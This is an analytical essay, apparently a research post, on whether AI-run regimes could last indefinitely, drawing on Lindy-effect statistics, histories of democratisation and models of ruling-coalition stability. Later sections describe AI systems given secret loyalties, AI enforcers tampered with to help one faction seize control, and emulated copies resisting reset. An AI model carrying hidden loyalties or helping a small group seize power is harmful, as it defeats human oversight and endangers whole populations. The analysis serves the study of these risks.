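A regime that is 50 years old has an even chance of reaching 100 and a one in three chance of reaching 150. This is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a regime of age t₀ reaches age t is t₀/t raised to some power, called the exponent. Different accounts of the Lindy effect imply different exponents. The example above has an exponent of 1, which makes the median remaining life equal to the current age. For the average remaining life to equal the current age, the exponent must be 2. Ord also describes a model from the writer Nassim Taleb in which a thing's strength rises and falls at random until it drops below some minimum, which gives an exponent of one half.

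The choice matters a great deal over a million years:

| Age of regime | Chance of reaching a million years, exponent ½ | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion |
| 14 years (median for modern autocracies) | 1 in 270 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 77 years (Communist Party rule in China) | 1 in 114 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 170 million |
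| 1,000 years | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

Every version of the argument gives little reason to expect a new regime to last and more reason to expect an old one to. But Ord advises caution about extreme predictions, because the Lindy effect may hold only within a limited range of ages, and an unmodelled factor could cut off the longest lifespans.

Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, found the same sensitivity when they applied the effect to signals from alien technology. Under one version of the law, which corresponds to an exponent of 2 in the table, a signal detected from Earth has a 95 percent chance of lasting less than 20 years in total. When they instead assumed that a lifespan was equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude up to a billion years, the 95 percent limit was close to a billion years.

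The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the exponent-1 version with a different argument. Suppose someone comes across a thing at a random moment in its life. That moment has an even chance of falling in the first half, in which case the thing will last at least as long again as it already has. The moment also has a 95 percent chance of falling within the middle 95 percent, in which case the remaining life is between 1/39 of the current age and 39 times it. For Communist Party rule in China, that range is about 2 to 3,000 more years.

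Gott tested this method on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day a paper of his appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the predicted range. About 94 percent of the 313 world leaders in power when the paper appeared also left office within the predicted range.

These results show that Gott's ranges are well calibrated, but not that things get safer with age. Ord points out that if someone guessed, in every year of every person's life, that the person would live as long again as they already had, half the guesses would be too high and half too low. The guesses would still be terrible, because they imply that a baby will die soon and a ninety-year-old will live another ninety years. Gott's method is most useful to someone who knows only a thing's age. It doesn't apply to a planned or newly founded regime, because nobody has come across that regime at a random point in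 its life.

### How close to zero the hazard could be

Ord shows that the Lindy effect can appear even when every regime has a constant hazard, as long as observers don't know what that hazard is. The effect therefore doesn't require regimes to grow stronger as they age.

Suppose half of all new regimes have a 5 percent chance of falling each year and the other half have a 0.1 percent chance. After a century, nearly all the fragile regimes have fallen, and more than 99 percent of the survivors are sturdy. The average annual risk has dropped from about 2.5 percent to about 0.14 percent, even though no individual regime has become safer. An observer who couldn't tell the two kinds apart at the start would now be confident that any given survivor was sturdy.

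Ord treats the case in which the hazard k could be anything from zero up to some maximum K, with every value equally likely. Averaging the survival curves e^(−kt) over all these values gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

When Kt is large, this is very close to 1/(Kt), and the estimated hazard at age t is close to 1/t, so it keeps falling for as long as the regime lasts. If K is 10 percent, the average hazard is 5 percent, as it is for modern autocracies. A regime known to have a hazard of exactly 5 percent would have no realistic chance of lasting a million years. Uncertainty about the hazard raises that chance to 1 in 100,000, almost all of which comes from the possibility that the true hazard is at most a few in a million a year.

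For this reason, Ord stresses that the Lindy effect persists only if the true hazard might be arbitrarily close to zero. If the hazard is certain to be above some minimum, however small, the estimated hazard eventually stops falling and the effect fades. In the example with two kinds of regime, the estimate can never drop below 0.1 percent. So a defender can't use the Lindy effect to show that the hazard has no such minimum, because the argument already assumes this.

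The historical record offers little evidence that the Lindy effect applies to ordinary states. If ancient empires had differed widely in their underlying hazards, the sturdier ones would have made up a growing share of the survivors, and the overall hazard would have fallen with age. Arbesman and Ciliberti instead found roughly constant hazards. With so many lifespans already on record, one more surviving old state shouldn't change anyone's estimate much. No such record exists for AI-run regimes, so the age of the first one would change estimates more.

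Even on the most generous Lindy curve, the probability of survival falls toward zero, so a regime that follows one is certain to end eventually. A regime could last forever only if its actual hazard fell quickly. A falling estimate of a constant hazard wouldn't be enough.

How much an observer should learn from a regime's survival depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone might start with a 10 percent credence that an AI-run regime has a hazard of zero, and 90 percent that its hazard is 5 percent a year, like that of other autocracies. If the regime lasted a century, that person should become 94 percent confident that the hazard is zero. But they would have left out other possibilities, such as a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a year. A regime with that hazard has a 99 percent chance of surviving its first century, so a century of survival would hardly help distinguish it from a permanent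 one.

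## Rulers who change their minds or choose to liberalize

A regime can also end because the person in charge no longer wants it. Skeptics can build an argument on this that doesn't depend on coups, invasions or old age:

1. A regime lasts only while nobody who is able to change it decides to.
2. Over a long enough period, someone who is able to change it will decide to.
3. Every regime will therefore end, or turn into something its founders did not intend.

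The first premise is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on the second. If there were even a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a ruler would decide to dismantle the regime, it would almost certainly not last a million years. But the second premise fails if the yearly chance shrinks fast enough, perhaps because the ruler's opinions become fixed or because the ruler gives up the power to change the regime.

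Rulers bring down their own regimes for different reasons. Some change their values and no longer want what the regime was for. Others change strategy because they think another system would better serve the goal they always had, usually power. Others make a mistake while trying to save the regime. AI could make such mistakes rarer by improving forecasts and advice, and a ruler with no rivals and no restless subjects would have little reason to change strategy. A change of values requires neither error nor pressure, so such cases would be the skeptic's best evidence.

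### Gorbachev and Franco's heirs

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in 1985. Within five years he had relaxed censorship, let voters choose between candidates for a new parliament and given up the Party's legal monopoly on power. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. The political scientist Daniel Treisman argues in *Democracy by mistake* (2020) that Gorbachev did not intend this. Gorbachev's memoirs describe his goal as a more humane socialism, led by a reinvigorated Communist Party within the existing borders. Asked at the time whether he was moving left or right, he said he was "going around in circles". In 2011 he listed five mistakes he had made in office.

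Gorbachev's values mattered too. He commanded one of the largest armies in the world and mostly declined to use it to save the system. Treisman does not count it as a mistake when a ruler knowingly accepts a greater risk of losing power to avoid bloodshed. The colleagues who chose Gorbachev as leader had also misjudged him. One of them, Vitaly Vorotnikov, wrote that they had believed in him for a very long time and understood what was happening far too late.

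In Spain, General Francisco Franco tried to make his dictatorship outlive him. He packed its official bodies with hardliners, named Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and said that everything was "tied up, and well tied". Franco died in November 1975. The following year Juan Carlos, now king, made Adolfo Suárez prime minister. Suárez was a career official of the regime whose ambition Franco had considered dangerous. He asked Franco's parliament, the Cortes, to approve a law that would replace it with an elected one, and in November 1976 its members agreed by 425 votes to 59.

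Few of those members of the Cortes had become democrats. Many hoped for a place in the new system, and the old one looked unlikely to last long without Franco. Juan Carlos wanted to preserve the monarchy and thought this required modern political institutions. His reforms and their vote were therefore mainly changes of strategy, which Franco had made possible by choosing the wrong heir. A defender of the permanence thesis can reply that Franco could not check what Juan Carlos would want after Franco's death, whereas a future ruler might be able to inspect and test an AI successor.

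### Conceding from strength

Chiang Ching-kuo took over Taiwan's one-party state from his father, Chiang Kai-shek. In 1986 he tolerated the founding of an illegal opposition party, and in 1987 he lifted martial law after 38 years. He died in January 1988. Under his successor, Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan held its first full legislative election in 1992 and its first direct presidential election in 1996. The ruling party, the Kuomintang, won both and held the presidency until 2000.

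Dan Slater and Joseph Wong (2012) use Taiwan to explain why a strong party might give up dictatorship. Unlike a military government, which has to leave office when it allows democracy, a ruling party can hold free elections and win them. Slater and Wong argue that a party is likely to take this risk under three conditions. It must be strong enough to expect to win, usually because people credit it with years of economic growth. It must have received a clear warning that its power is past its peak, such as a bad election result, an economic crisis, mass protests or the threat of losing a foreign patron. And its leaders must decide that reform is a better way to hold on to power than repression.

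Taiwan's ruling Kuomintang was still strong, but it had signs that its support was weakening. Its share of the vote had begun to slip in the early 1980s, despite repression and heavily skewed electoral districts. Inside Story also points to demands for reform from civil society and a growing Taiwanese nationalist opposition. Chiang Ching-kuo's decision to liberalize therefore looks like a change of strategy. He may also have come to value democracy for its own sake, but he died before it could hurt his party, so this was never tested.

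Slater and Wong apply the same theory to South Korea and Indonesia. *The Strength to Concede* (Slater and Wong, 2013) names Singapore, Malaysia and China as countries whose ruling parties could have benefited from conceding democracy but had not done so. In 2012 they thought Singapore's ruling party was ideally placed to concede, after a mild setback in the 2011 election. It was still winning elections under much the same system in 2025. They thought Malaysia's ruling party had missed its best chance in 1998, but it stayed in power for another twenty years before losing an election.

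In Democracy Paradox's *Michael Miller on the Unexpected Paths to Democratization* (2021), the political scientist Michael Miller finds that even a party confident of winning elections needs some push before it democratises. He says that Vladimir Putin and the Chinese Communist Party would probably win a free national election, but they would have to worry about the elections after that and would lose some of their power to make policy in the meantime.

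This research gives the skeptic limited support. It explains why strong regimes sometimes concede, but Slater and Wong think a party is unlikely to do so at the height of its power. In their theory, a party concedes only after a warning, and a ruler with complete and lasting control of the world might never get one.

### Democracy by mistake

Treisman studied how often rulers had meant to democratise. He began with 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratisation, then dropped 46 because he could find no democratic reform behind them. Treisman's *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* (2020) gives the example of Chile in 1909, which one database counted only because enough men had learned to read to qualify for the vote. For each of the other 270, he summarised the events using histories, memoirs, newspapers and other sources, then judged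 whether a mistake by the ruler had contributed to the outcome.

Treisman counts a ruler's choice as a mistake if a better one was available, given the real odds. A ruler can therefore make a mistake by reasoning well from bad information, but taking the best available gamble and losing does not count as one. The table gives average shares across the eight definitions, with the range in brackets.

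| Path to democracy | How Treisman identified it | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Ruler still in place when reform was announced, no probable mistake | 23% (14–31%) |
| Unintended but unavoidable | Ruler replaced before reform was announced, no probable mistake | 3% (1–6%) |
| By mistake | At least one probable mistake contributed | 74% (67–85%) |

The classification favours mistakes as an explanation, because one significant error is enough to put a case in that category even if the ruler later chose reform. Treisman classifies Spain this way. Deciding what counts as an error also requires judging what would have happened otherwise. A research assistant who independently classified 14 of the cases from the same sources agreed with Treisman that 12 involved mistakes. Treisman found two or more mistakes in half of all cases, so he could be wrong about many of them without overturning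 the main result.

If most regimes that democratised did so through error, a ruler with better advice might have avoided democratising. The most common mistake, which contributed to about 26 percent of cases, was needlessly alienating the army or security services. Badly handled elections and violence that backfired each contributed to about 22 percent. A ruler could not alienate perfectly loyal AI enforcers, meaning AI systems that do the policing, military, administrative or judicial work a regime once needed people for.

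However, some rulers ignored good advice, and better forecasts would have helped them only if they had believed them. In *Democracy by Mistake*, a later account for general readers in Asterisk, Treisman describes how the French king Louis-Philippe lost his throne in 1848. As riots spread through Paris, Adolphe Thiers, whom the king had asked to form a government, begged him to extend the vote from about 0.5 percent of the population to 0.8 percent, but the king refused.

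### Liberalisation without pressure

Even rulers who chose democracy deliberately were rarely free to do as they liked. Treisman compared the record with five theories of why rulers choose democracy: to prevent a revolution, to motivate citizens to fight, to reduce patronage, to win votes against a rival faction, or to settle a long deadlock. Only about a third of the deliberate cases fit one of them. In the rest, rulers democratized for other reasons, including foreign occupation and international pressure. A ruler who controlled the whole world would face hardly any of these pressures.

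Miller's figures also suggest that few transitions to democracy were unforced concessions. He told Democracy Paradox that of 139 transitions since 1800, roughly 100 closely followed a violent shock such as a coup or civil war. In 37, an established ruling party allowed democracy and later won power under it, and 10 cases fit both. About a dozen fit neither, and some of the rulers in those cases may have been under other kinds of pressure.

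None of these numbers gives the chance that an unpressured ruler will liberalise. Treisman and Miller started from countries that democratised, so they did not count the secure rulers who considered reform and rejected it, or who never considered it. Sixty voluntary concessions would be many if only a hundred rulers had been in a position to make them, but few if ten thousand had. Treisman acknowledges that we can learn little about why rulers make mistakes by studying democratisations alone.

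Djuve and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they recorded every kind of regime ending since 1789. Liberalisation guided by the people in power was the third most common kind, behind military coups and a mixed category of other guided changes, such as a monarchy's conversion into a republic. But a guided liberalisation can still be forced. Some of those in the data date from 1848, when revolutions were spreading across Europe.

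The fourth king of Bhutan, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, may be the closest historical example of an unforced change of mind. In 1998 he handed the daily business of government to a council of ministers and gave the National Assembly the power to remove him by a two-thirds vote. In 2001 he ordered work to begin on a constitution, which would require future kings to retire at 65. He abdicated in 2006, aged 51, and Bhutan held its first general election in 2008. When many of his subjects asked him to keep his powers, he answered that a country should not depend on one person who held the throne by birth rather than merit.

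Even the king of Bhutan had reasons to worry. India had absorbed the neighbouring monarchy of Sikkim in 1975. In the early 1990s his government's crackdown on Nepali-speaking protesters had driven around 100,000 people out of the country, and while Bhutan drafted its constitution, a rebellion was undermining the king of Nepal. He may have concluded that a limited monarchy was more likely to survive, and his son still reigns.

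Studies that count only moves to democracy also leave out rulers who kept power but changed what they used it for, as Mao's successors did when they gave up class struggle. Such changes would refute the claim that one set of values can last for millions of years, and they may be more common than voluntary abdications. By omitting these changes, the studies understate the evidence for the skeptic's view.

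### A ruler who never dies

MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last forever if nobody outside it interfered.

Suppose a single Stalin rules the whole world and his AI enforcers always obey him. (This is simpler than having several copies of him, who might quarrel.) Coups, wars and succession crises no longer threaten the regime. But if he can still revise any rule, the regime lasts only as long as he wants to keep it. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the chance that he decides to end it in any fifty-year period could average at most about 1 in 29,000.

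Nobody knows whether a ruler could stay committed to keeping power for a million years. No ruler is reliably known to have reigned for even a hundred, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued that immortality would not keep anyone's values fixed. A ruler who keeps power can still give it up later, but he may never get it back once he does, so a single lasting change of mind would be enough to end his rule.

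The chance that a ruler will liberalize might fall with time, however. Treisman found in other research that reformist autocrats tend either to democratize or to lose power fairly quickly, so long-serving autocrats are rarely reformers. Autocrats also become less active after their first year in office. If the same were true of undying rulers, one who had lasted a thousand years would be less likely than a new one to give up power, which would be another example of the Lindy effect. This would make the second premise less certain, but the regime would still depend on one person's decisions.

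To end that dependence, the ruler would have to give up his ability to change the regime. He could, for instance, order his AI enforcers to refuse any later command to change it. They would then have to refuse even if he discovered a terrible flaw in the original plan or simply grew tired of it. If he had sought power in order to do as he pleased, he would be losing some of that power.

Finnveden and colleagues grant that perhaps almost no humans would build an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later change, but they don't estimate how likely this is. If this is true, most undying rulers would leave their regimes open to revision.

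A ruler with a very long time to reconsider may decide to give up power, but he may also decide to lock the regime in place, and both choices are irreversible. Suppose that each year he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving up power and a 1 in 10,000 chance of locking the regime in place. The chance that he gives up power first is then about 10 in 11. If the two figures are swapped, the chance that he locks the regime in place first is about 10 in 11. The skeptic's second premise is that a ruler will eventually want to change the regime, but the same reasoning suggests that he will eventually want to make it unchangeable. Which happens first depends on the ruler's character rather than on how much time he has.

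### Why a ruler might accept being bound

MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences precisely. This would be easiest for digital minds, whose code others could edit, but he thinks neuroscience might make it possible for biological people too. A religious zealot might choose to be unshakeably certain of the faith. A political extremist might adopt an irrevocable preference for one party as proof of loyalty. Some preferences would be self-perpetuating, such as the wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep that wish. Someone who had made this change would never feel thwarted by it, unlike a ruler whose enforcers disobeyed his later orders.

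A follower seems more likely than a sole ruler to let their beliefs be fixed as proof of loyalty, since a sole ruler has nobody to impress. But the ruler may once have been a follower. If a movement required this modification of its members as they rose through its ranks, whoever ended up in charge might already have fixed beliefs. A skeptic who relies on rulers valuing their freedom to reconsider has to assume that they still have that freedom when they take power.

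A ruler could also make a regime permanent gradually. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could at first invest in only a few decades of stability, then in a few centuries, as its leaders grew more confident about what they wanted. There might never be a single decision to bind the future. The first steps might not need an ideological motive, because AI could speed up wars and political upheavals so much that human rulers would need unusual stability just to stay in power for a normal lifetime.

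MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" works in a similar way. In his example, leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. If the periods kept doubling, 17 of them would cover a million years. A ruler with a 10 percent chance of turning back before each period would have about a 17 percent chance of lasting through all 17. With the same 10 percent chance every decade instead, the ruler would have practically no chance of lasting a million years.

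The difference comes from the assumption that the ruler reconsiders only between periods. This holds for the later periods only if the ruler cannot change course for hundreds of thousands of years at a time. Security against enemies, the subject of MacAskill's example, would not ensure this. Moving gradually makes self-binding easier to begin, but the ruler still has to accept it at some point.

Defenders can also argue that a dominant ruler would rarely want to change course, whether or not they were bound to it. MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, and that a world dictator would never have to justify anything or even hear an opposing view. The population might sincerely support the regime because its designers had made people that way. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative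 or psychopathic. Such a person would be unlikely to have a change of heart like the one the king of Bhutan may have had. Still, MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might choose to give up power or to reflect at length on their values.

Complete security could also make it easier to give up power. Many dictators cling to office partly because they expect prison or death if they leave, and no promise from a successor can fully reassure them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI systems could solve this kind of problem by enforcing agreements that the parties would not otherwise trust each other to keep. A ruler with such systems could retire with a more reliable guarantee of safety than a successor's promise.

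## Factions inside a very small ruling group

A ruler who never wavers can still fall to the people around him. Skeptics can turn this into an argument against any regime that more than one person runs:

1. Some members of a ruling group would gain by expelling the others.
2. Nobody outside the group can force its members to keep their promises to one another.
3. Over a long enough period, members will therefore turn on each other, and the regime will end.

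Advanced AI could reduce the ruling group to a handful of people and change what they can promise each other.

### Why the ruling coalition might shrink

Dictators have always needed a lot of help. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik gives the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ordered Romania's security forces to disperse a hostile crowd in December 1989. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against them, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. According to Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), a central idea of recent research is that rulers must share power to keep the support of people beyond their inner circle.

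AI enforcers could replace soldiers like those who deserted Ceaușescu, as well as police and officials. A regime might also depend less on taxpayers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a future, which he considers unlikely but catastrophic, in which capable AI and humanoid robots end the mutual dependence of capital and labour, so that a country's output and military strength no longer depend on its population.

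The ruling coalition, meaning the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power, might then consist only of those who can command the machines, such as a head of government, a general and the head of an AI company.

### What selectorate theory predicts

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), relates a ruler's security to the size of two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with some formal part in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs, and corresponds to the ruling coalition. A challenger who takes power could later replace the people who helped, so each of them has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the new ruler's lasting coalition.

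Suppose a dictator needs 1,000 supporters out of a million party members and spends $1 billion a year rewarding them. Each supporter gets $1 million, and a defector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping such a position. If AI reduces the number of supporters needed to 100, the same budget would pay each one $10 million, and a defector's chance would fall to 1 in 10,000. The dictator could pay them less than $10 million, keep the difference, and still have supporters who are more loyal than before.

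The argument that AI would make dictators safer by shrinking their coalitions assumes that a million people could do a supporter's job. If three people each control a third of a country's AI systems, nobody can replace them. The selectorate has shrunk along with the coalition, so a defector can be fairly sure that the next ruler will need him.

The theory also assumes that supporters are interchangeable and that an outside challenger has to bid for them. But in a group of three, two members can agree to get rid of the third without any outside challenger. The theory also assumes that money buys loyalty, but someone who already owns a third of the world's output may not care about owning more. He may care a great deal about who decides what happens to the world, and that power is harder to divide than money.

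Evidence from real regimes also suggests that size explains only part of the difference. Monarchies and military juntas both have small coalitions and small selectorates, but Geddes and colleagues find that about 2 percent of monarchies fail each year, compared with about 13 percent of military regimes. They prefer to classify autocracies by whose interests the leadership represents and whether its members can restrain the dictator. They also object that selectorate theory can't explain regime change, because it treats the sizes of the coalition and the selectorate as fixed.

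In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue that leaders liberalize when the population is the greater threat and make their regimes more autocratic when the elite is. If they are right, a ruler whose machines had removed any danger of revolution would have reason to narrow the ruling group further and little reason to widen it.

### How often insiders remove dictators

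Svolik counted 316 dictators who lost office by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. This leaves out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. For 303 of the 316, he could establish what had happened:

| How the dictator lost office | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
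| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik finds that insiders, meaning members of the dictator's inner circle, the government or the security forces, are the most common cause of a dictator's removal. This is still true when he leaves out dictators who lasted less than a year.

The table counts rulers, and the fall of a ruler often leaves the regime in place. Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Soviet regime lasted another 27 years. Geddes and colleagues find that only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War ended the regime. Many dictators die in office or hand over power according to the rules, so the 68 percent is not the chance that any given dictator will fall to insiders.

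Svolik traces these conflicts to two features of dictatorship. No independent authority can make a dictator and his allies keep their agreements, and either side can resort to violence. The allies' only real protection against a dictator who takes more than his share is the threat to overthrow him. If they are unsure that a rebellion would succeed, they may tolerate a small grab, and after several the dictator may be too strong to stop. Svolik expects dictators to become this strong only rarely, though Stalin did.

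Juntas are the closest we have to a test of rule by a few armed equals. If 13 percent of military regimes fail each year, such a regime has an even chance of lasting about five years and roughly a 1 in 1,060 chance of lasting fifty. Those odds are surprisingly poor for rulers who already control the weapons. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) explain in *Military Rule* that any officer with a few hundred troops could oust the leader. Senior officers can make promises on behalf of their subordinates in a disciplined army, but not in a divided one.

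Parties seem to help regimes last. Regimes whose military founders later created a civilian party lasted on average three times as long as those without one. The party may not have caused all of that gap, since a junta that falls in its first year has no time to found one. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that party regimes last longer than military ones because they are better at making credible deals to share power.

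Juntas are an imperfect guide to a ruling group with AI enforcers, however. *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes 1999) finds that transitions from military rule usually begin with splits among the officers, while factions in a ruling party have stronger reasons to stick together. Officers value the unity of the armed forces, and they can protect it by giving up government and returning to the barracks. Three people who owed everything to their control of AI systems might have no earlier career to return to. That would give them more reason to keep power together, but each would also have more to lose if the others turned on them.

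### Why three rivals can be stable

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out when a group like this would hold together. In their model, each member has a known amount of power, and nobody can make a binding promise. Any subgroup with more than half of the total power can expel the rest for good. Those who remain share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each member wants to belong to the smallest group that will last.

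A group is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both able and willing to expel the rest. The three economists find such groups by starting with the smallest. One person alone is self-enforcing, but two people with unequal power are not, because the stronger has more than half of their combined power and will expel the weaker.

If three members have power 3, 4 and 5, the total is 12, so expelling someone takes more than 6. No member can do this alone, but any two can, because even the weakest pair has 7. If the members with 4 and 5 expelled the member with 3, the member with 4 would go from a third of the spoils to four-ninths, but only until the member with 5 expelled him too. He therefore refuses. The weaker partner in each of the other pairs would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay.

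What protects the weakest member is that the other two can't trust each other. A change that looks minor can remove this protection:

| Powers | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three stay |
| 3, 4, 8 | The 8 expels both of the others |
| 3, 5, 5 | The two 5s expel the 3 |
| 3, 3, 5 | The two 3s expel the 5 |
| 4, 5 (after the 3 dies) | The 5 expels the 4 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The three weaker members expel the 10 |

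In the rows with a tie, the equal members can safely form a pair, because neither has more than half of their combined power. If the member with 4 loses one unit of power, the others expel the strongest member. In the last row, the newcomer is twice as strong as the next strongest member, but the other three have 12 of the 22 units and know they will be stable once he is gone.

Exact ties are unlikely, but a rule that makes expulsion harder can have a similar effect. Suppose an attack succeeds only with more than 60 percent of the group's power. The members with 4 and 5 can still expel the member with 3, since together they hold 75 percent. Afterwards the stronger of them would hold only 56 percent, too little to expel the other. They can therefore trust each other, and their rivalry no longer protects the weakest member. A group of three is stable only if no member can beat the other two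 and any two members expect that one would expel the other once the third was gone.

If members have nearly equal power, with no ties, and expulsion takes a simple majority, the self-enforcing groups have 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on, roughly doubling each time. If one member of a group of seven dies, three of the remaining six will expel the other three. If another member then dies, the stronger of the last two expels the weaker, so two deaths can reduce a government of seven to one.

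The alliance of Caesar, Pompey and Crassus in ancient Rome roughly fits this pattern. Crassus died in battle in 53 BCE, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war. The later pact between Octavian, Antony and Lepidus fits less well. Octavian pushed Lepidus out in 36 BCE. Antony had good reason to prevent this but did not, and he lost to Octavian five years later.

Real politicians can misjudge one another's strength, as Antony perhaps did, and may care about things other than their share. But the example is a problem for the skeptic's third premise, because a group of three selfish people who break every promise that doesn't suit them can still be stable. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin 2026), a survey of later research, also describes regimes in which rival factions balance because none can defeat the others. Such a balance could last a million years only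 if nobody's power ever shifted far enough to upset it.

### Seizing everything with AI

AI could shift power much faster than politics has before. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove an important safeguard, the need for many people to cooperate in seizing power. They describe three dangers. A leader could deploy AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could get exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at weapons development, strategy or hacking.

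Their concern includes coups in established democracies, but the same methods would work inside a ruling group. Suppose the member with power 3 had supervised the training of the AI systems that the member with 5 commands, and had secretly made them loyal to himself. His real power would be 8 out of 12, enough to expel both others. Even if he had not done this, they might fear that he had and strike first. The calculation that kept the three together depended on each member knowing the others' real power.

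Machines also make power easier to transfer. Two generals can't split a dead rival's officers between them and expect the officers to obey, but whoever captures a data centre might be able to retrain the AI systems in it. If the members with 4 and 5 units could capture the third member's machines intact, they could take two units and one unit respectively. Each would then have 6 and neither could expel the other, so both would have good reason to expel him. The third member might deter them by setting his machines to destroy themselves if anyone attacked him.

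A defender of the permanence thesis can accept all of this. A coup by one of the three would end their joint regime, but the new regime would have fewer rulers to quarrel. In older dictatorships, a split at the top could open the way to democracy, partly because a faction in trouble could look for allies among soldiers or the public. But a faction that loses its machines to a rival may find that nobody else has the power to help.

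### Pacts that machines enforce

The members of a ruling group might prefer an agreement that none of them could break. Svolik's explanation of why power-sharing fails depends on there being no independent authority to enforce agreements, and AI systems might become one. The group could give a share of its forces to AI enforcers whose only job was to defend any member the others attacked.

In the example with powers 3, 4 and 5, these enforcers would need power between 6 and 12 to protect each member without being able to take over by themselves. The most dangerous attack is by the two strongest members, who have 9 between them, on the weakest, who has 3. Enforcers with power of at least 6 would bring the defending side up to 9 as well. If they had more than 12, they could overpower all three members together.

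This range leaves little protection against tampering. If the member with 5 secretly controlled enforcers with power 6, he would have 11 of the 18 and could rule alone. Each member would want to inspect how the enforcers were built, probably with help from AI systems he trusted, and would have to worry about who had built those systems. The pact also depends on the enforcers staying loyal to it. A member who expected to be worse off under the pact would have a reason to attack before it took effect.

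Somebody also has to decide what the pact means, because the members can't foresee every dispute over a new invention or the control of another planet. If a majority can amend the terms, two members can vote to remove the third's protection. If amendments need everyone's consent, one member can block them forever. Keeping the terms fixed helps the case for permanence, but the members may not want it. They could leave hard cases to an AI judge, but whoever chose the judge's values would have settled many of the disputes in advance.

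Existing institutions do a weaker version of the same job. Svolik argues that politburos and ruling councils help dictators share power because regular meetings and formal rules make cheating easier for members to detect. China's leadership worked this way after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. But members who detect a violation may still be unable to stop it, and Egorov and Sonin note that China has since removed the restrictions on its top leader's power. AI enforcers could both reveal a violation and act on it. If they worked as intended, the skeptic's second premise would be false, and a small group could be much more stable than any junta.

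### A single ruler

Each expulsion shrinks the group, so a group of seven that never recruits anyone can lose at most six members before only one person is left and there can be no factions. The hazard from factions may be high at first, but unlike a constant hazard, it does not accumulate without limit.

In the past, rulers have had to keep recruiting allies, and Egorov and Sonin write that no dictator rules alone. But dictators who broke free of their allies' control have been fairly safe from them. Svolik points out that a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi and a stroke killed Stalin. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century and retired. Geddes finds that one-man regimes are relatively immune to internal splits but especially vulnerable to the leader's death and to violent overthrow. Defenders of the permanence thesis expect AI to remove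 both dangers.

A sole ruler would still need to be sure that no engineer or adviser could take over the machines. As long as he relied on people to build and repair them, those people would form a new ruling coalition, whatever their official positions. If AI systems did that work too, the factional argument would no longer apply, and a skeptic would need a different one, such as that the ruler's wishes would change.

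### A government of copies

MacAskill imagines a Stalin who fills the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. This arrangement seems to combine the advantages of a group with those of a single ruler. The copies could share the work and replace any copy that was lost. They would start with the same memories and beliefs, so they would not disagree about doctrine, at least initially.

But people with identical characters can want incompatible things. If Stalin wants communism to triumph, all his copies want the same outcome, but if he wants to rule personally, each copy wants a different person in charge. The copies would also know one another's weaknesses. Because Stalin had many of his old comrades shot, each copy could easily guess that the others were considering killing him.

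Two exact copies in exactly the same position have a reason for restraint that ordinary rivals lack. They will reach the same decision, so a copy who decides to attack should expect the other to attack as well, and holding back might then be better for both. This reasoning gets weaker as the copies take on different jobs and have different experiences. If one commands the army and the other runs the archives, they are no longer in the same position or equally powerful.

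Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, discussed a way around this in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He suggested that copies of a suitable person could form a group whose members were each willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. The group could then regularly delete copies that had diverged and replace them with fresh ones. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes resetting AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state to keep their goals from changing. A copy who cared mainly about his own survival would see a reset as death and would have strong reason to resist it.

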